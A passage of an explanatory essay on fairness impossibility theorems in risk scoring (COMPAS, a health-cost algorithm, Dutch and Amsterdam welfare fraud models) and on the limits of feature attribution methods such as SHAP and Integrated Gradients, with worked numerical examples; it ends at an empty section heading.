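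Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that equalising false negative rates had little effect on accuracy because the lists were short. People near the top of a ranking are likely to have the outcome, so replacing a few from one group with a few from another lowers accuracy only slightly. The result is consistent with the theorem, which allows a classifier to equalise false negative rates as long as PPVs or false positive rates may differ. The researchers measured accuracy for the list as a whole and did not try to equalise PPVs or false positive rates. They also tested the thresholds on historical records, not in live programmes.

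Separate thresholds do not always work so well. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard tool for choosing them across eight evaluations in areas such as lending, health care, education and criminal justice. The main measure was the demographic parity gap, which is the largest share of any group that a model flags or selects minus the smallest. The tool reduced this gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5.

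Much of the apparent failure came from measuring gaps for very small groups. One test set included seven Asian defendants and a single Native American defendant, so the treatment of one person could determine the largest gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the tool succeeded in 13 of the 14 cases with large gaps. The remaining case improved when the tool chose its thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. However, five of the 14 cases used the same law school records, so the 14 results are not all independent.

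In one lending study, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After a fairness adjustment, the ratio was close to 1, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, when only about 20% defaulted. The ratio alone does not show this overprediction. Part of the rise in predicted defaults came from a change in how the model balanced different kinds of error, which the study did not separate from the effect of the fairness rule. The study also did not measure calibration or PPV, so it shows how well a common remedy works but does not test the size of the disparity in Chouldechova's identity.

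### Stronger and weaker theorems

In 2026, Matsui Smola and Smola extended the impossibility by proving that passing a finite list of fairness criteria can never certify that two groups are the same in every respect. Each of their criteria compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, some other quantity will have different averages, even if the base rates are equal. This standard of fairness is very demanding because it treats every detectable difference between groups as a possible source of unfairness. A bank that cares only about a few error rates can check those rates directly.

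Their bound on approximate fairness is more useful for judging size. For a yes-or-no decision, it says that in each group

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in selection rates + largest gap in error rates) / difference in base rates

where TPR is the true positive rate, or 1 − FNR. In the loan example, TPR − FPR is 0.42 for group B and the base rates differ by 0.1, so the two gaps must add up to at least 4.2 points. They actually add up to 21.7, because the classifier flags 50% of one group and 40% of the other, and its false positive rates differ by 11.7 points. Most of that total comes from how this classifier works and not from the bound.

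Than's *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) identifies sources of disparity that do not depend on conflicting definitions. If even the best possible rule makes errors on 20% of one group and 5% of another, equal error rates require an error rate of at least 20% in both. A model that is too simple to represent one group's patterns can also perform worse on that group, however much data it has. Another theorem shows that when a perfect rule exists but training data are limited, the ratio of the groups' error rates, with a minimum value for the denominator, can average at least one quarter in the worst case. Equal error rates would give a ratio of 1, which satisfies the bound, so the bound alone does not force any disparity.

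Other results avoid the conflict by changing the theorem's assumptions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, after considering how an algorithm is likely to classify them. An institution can first equalise the algorithm's error rates across groups, then change the rewards or penalties until both groups comply equally often. The groups then have equal base rates, so the theorem no longer applies.

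This can require very unequal treatment. Suppose compliance costs one group 0 on average and the other 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Suppose also that complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points. If that decision is worth 1 to the first group, about 69% of its members comply. For the same share of the second group to comply, the decision has to be worth 3 to them. Many people would consider a threefold difference in rewards or fines less fair than the original difference in error rates. Penn and Patty show that equal stakes are sometimes enough, depending on how costs vary within each group. The approach cannot help with outcomes that people do not choose, such as a medical diagnosis.

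The conflict can also disappear if the outcome is a matter of degree. In an example from Elzayn and Goldin, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half both groups' outcomes are spread the same way. The groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3, and the predictions are far from perfect. Even so, the score is calibrated within both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same score. This depends on a convenient pattern in the data, so a bank that predicts the share of a loan a borrower will repay could still face the original conflict.

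### Keeping measures that conflict

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue for keeping all the conflicting definitions of fairness, whereas a common response to the theorem is to choose one and drop the others. They say that the conflicting measures represent different people's values, and that each captures part of an idea that no single formula covers. They also argue that training a model on several conflicting goals can stop it from exploiting the weaknesses of any one goal. Their evidence for this comes largely from research on other kinds of goals, such as recognising objects and estimating depth in images, so it is weaker support for keeping fairness measures in particular.

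Dai and Xiao want researchers to work out how much inconsistency is acceptable instead of trying to remove it. Choosing the tolerance is partly a moral decision, and Bell and colleagues recommend making it in advance with the people affected and experts in the field. The choice of measures matters just as much. If the bank in the loan example reported only FPR, FNR and PPV, it could truthfully say after its adjustment that no gap was larger than five points. Adding the default rate among unflagged applicants would reveal a gap of twelve points.

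## Did the fairness theorem describe the harms that scoring systems caused?

In the dispute over COMPAS that preceded the fairness theorem, each side used a different measure of fairness. Scoring systems have also hurt people in ways that did not depend on the choice of measure.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In May 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did next. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained them through a records request, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new charge within two years as reoffending. If a score of 5 or more counts as a prediction that someone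 will reoffend, the results are:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied in July that the proper test was predictive parity, or equal positive predictive values (PPV), and that COMPAS passed it. The last row of ProPublica's table largely supports this. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, about the same share of each group reoffended, with a slightly higher share among Black defendants.

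Kleinberg and colleagues released their proof in September 2016 and Chouldechova released hers in October, when the dispute over COMPAS was already under way. The theorem explained the dispute by showing that neither side had made an arithmetic error and that no realistic adjustment to COMPAS could satisfy both. The same pattern had appeared in a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, on which ProPublica modelled its tables. In that study, another score wrongly rated 42.7% of African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men.

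The theorem accounts for much of the disparity ProPublica found. If both groups had the overall PPV of 61% and the overall false negative rate of 37%, Chouldechova's identity would still give false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That 16-point gap is about three quarters of the actual 21-point gap. The rest arose mainly because COMPAS rated a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders as low risk.

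ProPublica also mistakenly kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had reoffended, while dropping those who had not. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it lowers the PPV, so higher-risk scores were wrong more often than either side thought.

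ProPublica measured how often scores were mistaken, not how many people stayed in jail because of them. Its companion article, *Machine Bias*, reported some individual cases. In Wisconsin, a judge cited a man's high score when sentencing him to two years in prison, then reduced the sentence to 18 months after one of the creators of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. This case is closer to a documented harm than any error rate is, but it happened because the judge used the score for the wrong purpose.

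A score can meet every fairness criterion on the recorded data and still treat people unfairly, because the data record charges rather than crimes. If two groups commit crimes equally often but the police catch more offenders in one, a score that predicted every charge perfectly would rate that group as riskier. It would still satisfy all the criteria, because perfect prediction is one of the theorem's exceptions.

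### A health score that predicted costs

American health systems use commercial scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such score using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The records included laboratory results and diagnoses as well as scores, so the researchers could compare the health of patients with the same score.

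A study of a health-care algorithm found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions. The algorithm used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care.

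The researchers estimated the effect by simulating a selection in which sicker Black patients below the threshold replaced healthier white patients above it. Black patients' share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study did not follow individual patients who missed out, but the programme had passed over many of the sickest patients, the group it was meant to help.

An audit of the recorded outcomes would not have revealed this bias, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Even a perfect forecast of costs, which would meet every fairness criterion, would have underestimated Black patients' needs. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of costs and health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84%. This is good evidence that the choice of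 outcome, rather than a conflict between definitions of fairness, caused the failure.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over six years, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

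The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to give benefit applications a risk score, and officials checked the riskiest by hand. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using applicants' nationality as one of the model's indicators was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee reported on the wider causes that December. It criticised the tax authority for treating whole groups of parents as suspects and for reclaiming a full year's benefits over small errors. It also blamed ministers and parliament for a law that made no allowance for hardship, and the courts for upholding that approach for years.

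According to these findings, the model contributed to the scandal, but only to a limited extent. Amnesty International (2023) also concluded that a discriminatory algorithm had helped to cause the scandal. But in one of the best-known cases, in 2014, the tax authority stopped the benefits of some 300 families because it suspected their childminding agency, not because of their scores.

Equal error rates might have spread the checks more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents, but they would not have reduced the penalty for a parent with a missing receipt. The theorem does not explain the discrimination either, since no trade-off forced the tax authority to use nationality.

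### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid another such scandal. The system would screen welfare applications and choose which ones to send to investigators. An investigation could involve requests for bank records or an unannounced home visit. More than half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations, find real problems in a higher share of them, and reduce bias below that of its caseworkers.

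The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. The city admitted that its labels were partly subjective.

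Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examined the system after the city shared its code and ran the journalists' tests on confidential data. The first model gave these results by citizenship:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
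| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants fared better in the first three rows, and non-Dutch applicants fared better in the last, where their flags were more often justified. The city chose to equalise the second measure, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The fairness theorem applies to that choice. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating. If the model had the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged would be proportional to the base rate, and so 27% higher for non-Dutch applicants. It was 29% higher. The city could therefore equalise this share only by letting the PPV or the false negative rate differ between the groups, unless the labels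 were wrong or the model became perfect.

The bias by region was larger. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, a standard technique that changes how much each example counts. An example's weight is

(share of its group × share of its label) / share of examples with both

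If 50% of all cases merit investigation but 60% of one group's cases do, that group's cases that merit investigation each get a weight of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and its other cases each get 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Weighting every group this way makes group and label unrelated in the weighted data.

On the earlier applications, this nearly equalised the false positive share for Western and non-Western nationals. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the disadvantage for full-time parents grew. The gap in the last row of the table also grew substantially, as one would expect if the model had dropped its least certain flags of non-Dutch applicants and kept the more reliable ones.

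Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show more generally who can be harmed by such a correction. They simulated medical data with accurate labels, in which a minority had a disease rate of 13.5% and everyone else 10%. Reweighting narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's false negative rate rose by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, while overall accuracy barely changed. In medicine, a missed case can mean missed treatment. In a fraud check, a missed case spares the applicant an investigation, so the same shift may help the group with the higher base rate.

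### Why Smart Check's bias reversed

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for the people it flagged. The bias was now reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. When the city had analyzed its caseworkers' decisions, it had found bias in the same directions.

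Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's own research platform, the model appeared to perform better and produced fewer false positives. Both comparisons are weak because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer test the two side by side. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for a flag was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data with so many investigation-worthy cases. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new bias.

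A more accurate model can reduce several fairness gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing one bias is mathematically guaranteed to increase another. The theorem does help explain why the gap in the accuracy of flags widened when the city reweighted the data. But it predicts wider gaps on other measures, whereas in the pilot the bias reversed on the measure that the city had just equalised.

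The results for men and women also suggest that the theorem does not explain what went wrong. The reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often on the earlier applications, but it wrongly flagged women more often in the pilot. Because the model had already been reweighted in both cases, the reversal must have had another cause, such as a change in the mix of applicants, a change in the investigators' judgments, or chance.

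Chance could have played a large part. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. A difference at least this large (22%) would occur almost one time in five even if the true rates were equal. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, a difference of at least 22% would occur by chance only about one time in 20. The city's platform called its bias analysis inconclusive, which seems fair for a sample this size.

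The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, explained that the team could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted perhaps another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, thought continuing would be hard to justify. By then the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on the caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

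The published accounts do not identify anyone harmed by the pilot, though some applicants presumably went through a needless investigation. In March 2022, before the reweighting results, an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called on the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that analysing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate, an objection that equal error rates would not have answered.

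### Is a gap in error rates unfair?

Some philosophers doubt that unequal error rates are unfair at all. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden imagined people in two rooms, each with a coin whose chance of landing heads is printed on it. An algorithm reads the label and predicts how the coin will land. With 100 people in each room and two kinds of coin, the results might be:

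| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins with a 75% chance of heads | 80 | 20 |
| Coins with a 25% chance of heads | 20 | 80 |
| Expected heads | 65 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 57% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 8% | 57% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% |

The algorithm predicts heads for every 75% coin and tails for every 25% coin, whichever room the coin is in. It uses the best information available, yet the false positive rate is seven times as high in room A. Hedden concluded that a fair algorithm can violate every one of the statistical criteria except calibration within groups. If he is right, the theorem shows a conflict between calibration and conditions that fairness does not require, and violating those conditions is not in itself evidence of unfairness.

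Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that the example leaves out the main difficulty in scoring people. A coin's label gives the chance for that coin, but a person's risk score reflects how often *similar* people reoffended. Someone has to decide which facts make people similar, and those facts may be less informative for one group than another. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman had earlier argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that unequal error rates suggest unfairness but don't prove it. The philosopher Benjamin Eva accepted much of Hedden's criticism but proposed a further condition, that the difference between two groups' average scores should match the difference between their base rates. The coin algorithm meets this condition, with average scores of 65% and 35%.

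In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel explained statistically why different error rates don't necessarily mean that a decision-maker treated two groups differently. With one threshold for everybody, any two people with the same risk get the same decision. But a group's false positive rate also depends on how many of its members are far above or below the threshold, so groups with different distributions of risk will usually have different error rates. Equalising the rates then means using a different threshold for each group, so that some people with the same risk get different decisions.

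Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) estimated that released defendants would commit about 7% more violent crime if false positive rates were equalised than under a single threshold that detained the same number of people. They also estimated that about 14% of the people detained under equalised rates would be released under the single threshold.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argued that calibrated scores can still be unfair. A lender that judged applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income, could reject reliable borrowers in poor areas even though its scores were calibrated for every racial group. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) therefore call for similar calibration across groups and a similar ability to distinguish people who will have the outcome from people who will not. Both are possible when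 base rates differ. COMPAS comes close to meeting the second condition, because it ranked a randomly chosen pair of defendants correctly about 62% of the time within each race. Petersen and colleagues also correct a common misreading of the theorem. Calibrated *scores* can coexist with equal error rates for the yes-or-no *decisions* based on them, because the conflict arises only when both conditions apply to the same thing.

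The coin example is persuasive as long as the labels on the coins are right. The labels in the health study were wrong because cost was a poor measure of need, and arrest records may be wrong in a similar way. So an unexplained gap in error rates is a good reason to check how the data were produced, even if equal error rates are the wrong goal.

### Choosing a measure in practice

Since the COMPAS dispute, institutions have found it harder to call a score fair without naming a measure. Amsterdam compared several definitions of fairness and gave reasons for its choice. Some governments have done less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

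Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes several statistical approaches to fairness in its guidance and warns that they can conflict. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it does not specify a fairness measure, so developers have to choose one.

New York City chose a fairness measure for employers. Since July 2023, they have needed a bias audit before using automated tools to screen job applicants. The audit reports each group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, which doesn't measure errors or calibration. The theorem had little influence on that rule, because the ratio comes from federal hiring guidelines of 1978.

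Dutch agencies have also begun to look for discrimination beyond the algorithm. *Voortgangsrapportage* (2025), a progress report on discrimination in public services, describes a trial of a broader discrimination test with the city of Arnhem, the customs service and the student finance agency. It found patterns of discrimination deeply embedded in government services and noted that compensating victims can cost billions.

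Amsterdam next addressed the data. In a 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks can show how often each group's applications contain errors, which is hard to learn from cases that caseworkers selected because they looked suspicious.

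## Do attribution methods that satisfy the axioms show what a model will do?

Fairness measures describe how a score treats groups, but someone refused a loan usually wants to know which facts counted against them and what they could change. Attribution methods are meant to help by giving each input feature a number for its part in the model's output. If the average applicant scores 50 and this one scores 38, a method might attribute −15 to the applicant's debts and +3 to their income.

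The two best-known attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, owe much of their reputation to axioms. Both satisfy the axioms their inventors chose, so they avoid the kind of conflict found in voting and risk scores. But it is unclear whether the applicant can learn anything about how the model behaves from numbers that satisfy those axioms.

### Two ways to divide up a prediction

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up each feature's effect on the way. Feature i receives

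(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here ∂F/∂xᵢ, the slope in feature i, is the rate at which the output F changes when only that feature changes. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all features. A feature's attribution is therefore its difference from the baseline multiplied by its average slope along the line.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the others take values from reference data. With d features, feature i receives

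φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The bracket is the change when feature i joins the set, and the factor in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before it. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so the SHAP software usually approximates the sum.

For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², the output rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1 at an input of (1, 1). Integrated Gradients attributes 1/3 of this increase to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, while SHAP with the same baseline attributes 1/2 to each. Integrated Gradients averages the slope in each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Both features equal t on this line, with t going from 0 to 1, so the slope in x₁ is t², which averages 1/3, and the slope in x₂ is 2t², which averages 2/3. SHAP instead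 raises the features one at a time and averages over the two possible orders. Raising either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the feature raised second gets the whole increase, and each feature is second in one of the two orders.

### What the axioms guarantee

Both answers satisfy the four axioms that people most often cite:

- **Completeness:** the attributions sum to the output minus a baseline output, which is 1 in the example.
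- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two features that play interchangeable roles in the model, and have equal values, get equal attributions.

These axioms are sensible. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that linearity suits models that combine the votes of several smaller models. Completeness keeps attributions on the same scale as the output. Sundararajan and his colleagues also wanted implementation invariance, which means that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that some popular rival methods, including DeepLIFT, violate that axiom.

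The stronger argument for these methods is uniqueness. Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies the four axioms in his setting. Lundberg and Lee proved a version of this result for models from three properties, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists as local accuracy (another name for completeness), missingness and consistency. There are similar uniqueness theorems for Integrated Gradients.

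Two methods can each be the only one that satisfies its axioms and still disagree, because each uniqueness theorem starts from a different class of methods. Shapley's theorem uses only the values v(S). In the example these are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the same as for the model x₁x₂, so they don't distinguish the features. Integrated Gradients also uses the slopes between the baseline and the input, which change when x₂ is squared. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each uniqueness theorem for Integrated Gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result still depends on assumptions. Proving that only one method has certain properties also doesn't show that the user needs those properties.

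### One attribution, three behaviours

A model with a single feature makes the gap easy to see. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1.

| Model | Formula | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 3x up to x = 2/3, then 4 − 3x | 1 | Output falls three times as fast |
| C | 2x up to x = 1/2, then 1 | 1 | No change |

All three models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to this difference, and there is only one feature, so every complete method must give that feature an attribution of 1 in all three models. In model B, for example, Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 3 over the first two thirds of the line and −3 over the last third, which gives 1.

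People read attributions as statements about direction. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, a medical paper that uses Shapley values, says a positive attribution means "the feature generally increases the output of the model". That reading is right for model A. In model B, x has raised the output relative to the baseline, but an applicant who raised x further would lose points.

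### The theorem on guessing

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with any number of features and any method that is complete and linear. Researchers had already reported many failures of attribution methods when the preprint came out in December 2022, and the paper cites those failures as its motivation.

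In the theorem, the user's question is a hypothesis test, a choice between two claims about the model. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower their score. A test is any rule, possibly random, that takes the attributions and picks a claim. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "raise" across all models in which the score would rise, and its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "lower" across all models in which the score would fall. Someone who ignores the attributions and says "raise" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. Guessing always gives a total of 100%, and according to the theorem, no test that uses only the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

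Models A and B have equal attributions, so a test based on attributions must return "raise" with the same probability q for both. It is right about A with probability q and right about B with probability 1 − q. Showing the user the prediction as well would not help, because both models make the same prediction.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour can change near the input without changing much elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the baseline, or for SHAP some of the reference data, must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the baseline were right next to the input, the attribution would measure a local change.

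For models with many features, the argument follows from the axioms. We can add to any model g a function h that depends only on feature j and is zero at both the baseline and the input, but steep near the input. By the dummy axiom, h contributes nothing to the other features' attributions. By completeness, it contributes nothing to feature j's either, because its output is the same at the baseline and the input. Linearity then gives g + h the same attributions as g. Since h can have any slope at the input, g + h can rise or fall there at any rate. (Model B is model A plus such a function, with a slope of −4 at the input.) For SHAP, h must also average zero over the reference data, so there must be some data away from the input where its values can balance out.

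The theorem also covers two other common uses of attributions. One is finding spurious features, which a model relies on but shouldn't. For the function h on its own, feature j gets an attribution of zero even though the output depends steeply on it. The other is recourse, or advice on how to get a different decision. In model C, the feature gets full credit for the score, but increasing it slightly has no effect.

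### Trained models and simpler tools

A theorem about the worst case in a rich class could be irrelevant to the models people train. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* addresses this with experiments on eight datasets. For each test, the paper plots the share of true cases caught against the share of false alarms, varying how large an attribution must be to count. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients often ran close to it. These curves are decent evidence that the failure occurs in trained models, but the paper doesn't give a single score for each method that would measure the size of the failure.

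Bilodeau and colleagues also showed that the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time for some simple polynomials, so the problem is not limited to contrived functions. For example, with a baseline of 0, the attribution for the function x − x² is positive for every input between 0 and 1, but the function decreases once x passes 1/2. If inputs are spread evenly over that range, the attribution has the wrong sign half the time.

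Simpler tools can do better because they do not have to satisfy completeness. The plain gradient at the input is 1 for model A, −3 for B and 0 for C, which is the right answer for a small enough change. It would poorly explain how B's output went from 0 to 1, because the gradient is negative although the output increased.

Querying the model directly works too. Entering x = 1.01 gives 1.01 for A, 0.97 for B and 1 for C. More features or a wider neighbourhood require more queries, and in one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples about 20,000 are enough. Random queries can miss a small region where the model behaves differently, but the risk falls quickly as the number of queries grows. If the region makes up a thousandth of the neighbourhood, the chance that 5,000 queries all miss it is less than 1%. A bank could run that many through an ordinary credit model at little cost. The applicant usually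 can't query the model, and querying a very large model might be expensive even for its owner.

### Features that make no difference

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticized Shapley values using logic instead of slopes. They looked at sets of features that are enough to guarantee a prediction. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature would lose the guarantee. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

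One of their examples works like a switch. When x₁ is 1, the output copies x₂, and when x₁ is 0, it copies x₃. For the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. Fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees this, so x₃ is irrelevant. But its Shapley value is 1/8. The calculation also covers cases where x₁ is not yet fixed, and there x₃ can matter:

- With nothing fixed, setting x₃ to 1 raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4, and this case has a weight of 1/3.
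- With only x₂ fixed at 0, it raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2, with a weight of 1/6.
- Once x₁ is fixed at 1, it changes nothing.

The total is 1/12 + 1/24, or 1/8. The opposite error is also possible. For the input (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant, but its Shapley value is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel.

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features to find out how common this is. They counted a function if the problem occurred for at least one input. By that measure, an irrelevant feature got a non-zero value in 99.7% of the functions and ranked above a relevant one in 61.7%, and a relevant feature got zero in 11.9%. The rates are lower when counted by input. An irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or about 10%.

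They then trained decision trees on six small datasets with up to ten yes-or-no features. The share of inputs with the wrong order ranged from 3% to 59%, and was about 31% over all 3,200 inputs. Because of approximation error, which is unrelated to the axioms, the SHAP software reproduced the exact Shapley order of the features for only 3.5% of the inputs.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that such functions also exist for larger numbers of features. With four or more, the irrelevant feature can even have the largest value. For example, suppose an alarm sounds when its master switch is on and exactly one of three sensors is off. If the switch and all the sensors are on, the alarm is silent, and turning the switch off would not change that. The switch still gets a value of 0.17, while each sensor gets about −0.12. However, the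 proof guarantees few such cases. Even for the milder problem of an irrelevant feature with a non-zero value, its lower bound is fewer than 256 functions of four features, although the full count had found 65,320.

### A good answer to another question

None of these examples violates the dummy axiom, which requires zero attribution only for a feature that never affects the output. In the switch, x₃ affects the output whenever x₁ is 0. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an earlier claim that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. A reader would naturally take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained, but the axiom doesn't guarantee zero for a feature that doesn't affect that one prediction.

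A defender of Shapley values can therefore reply that they have a different purpose, which is to divide the gap between this output and the average output among the features. For someone who knows none of the features, learning that x₃ is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely, so giving x₃ some credit is reasonable. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) supports part of this reply. It explains that Shapley values depend on sets of features other than the minimal ones, and concludes that they are not a valid way to summarise minimal sets.

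Under this reply the mathematics still holds, but the scores don't provide much of what users want. An applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt has little use for a fair division of the gap. Critics have also tried to repair the method. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes a new definition of the scores that avoids all the known bad cases and requires changes to the existing software that hardly affect its speed.

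Attributions can also mislead users who want to learn about the world rather than the model. Suppose one measurement is a patient's true signal plus background noise, and a second measurement is the noise alone. A good model subtracts the second from the first, so the second gets a non-zero attribution even though it has no statistical connection with the illness. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the many methods that do this. The attribution describes the model correctly, but a doctor who took the second measurement for a symptom would be wrong. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

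### Would smoother models help?

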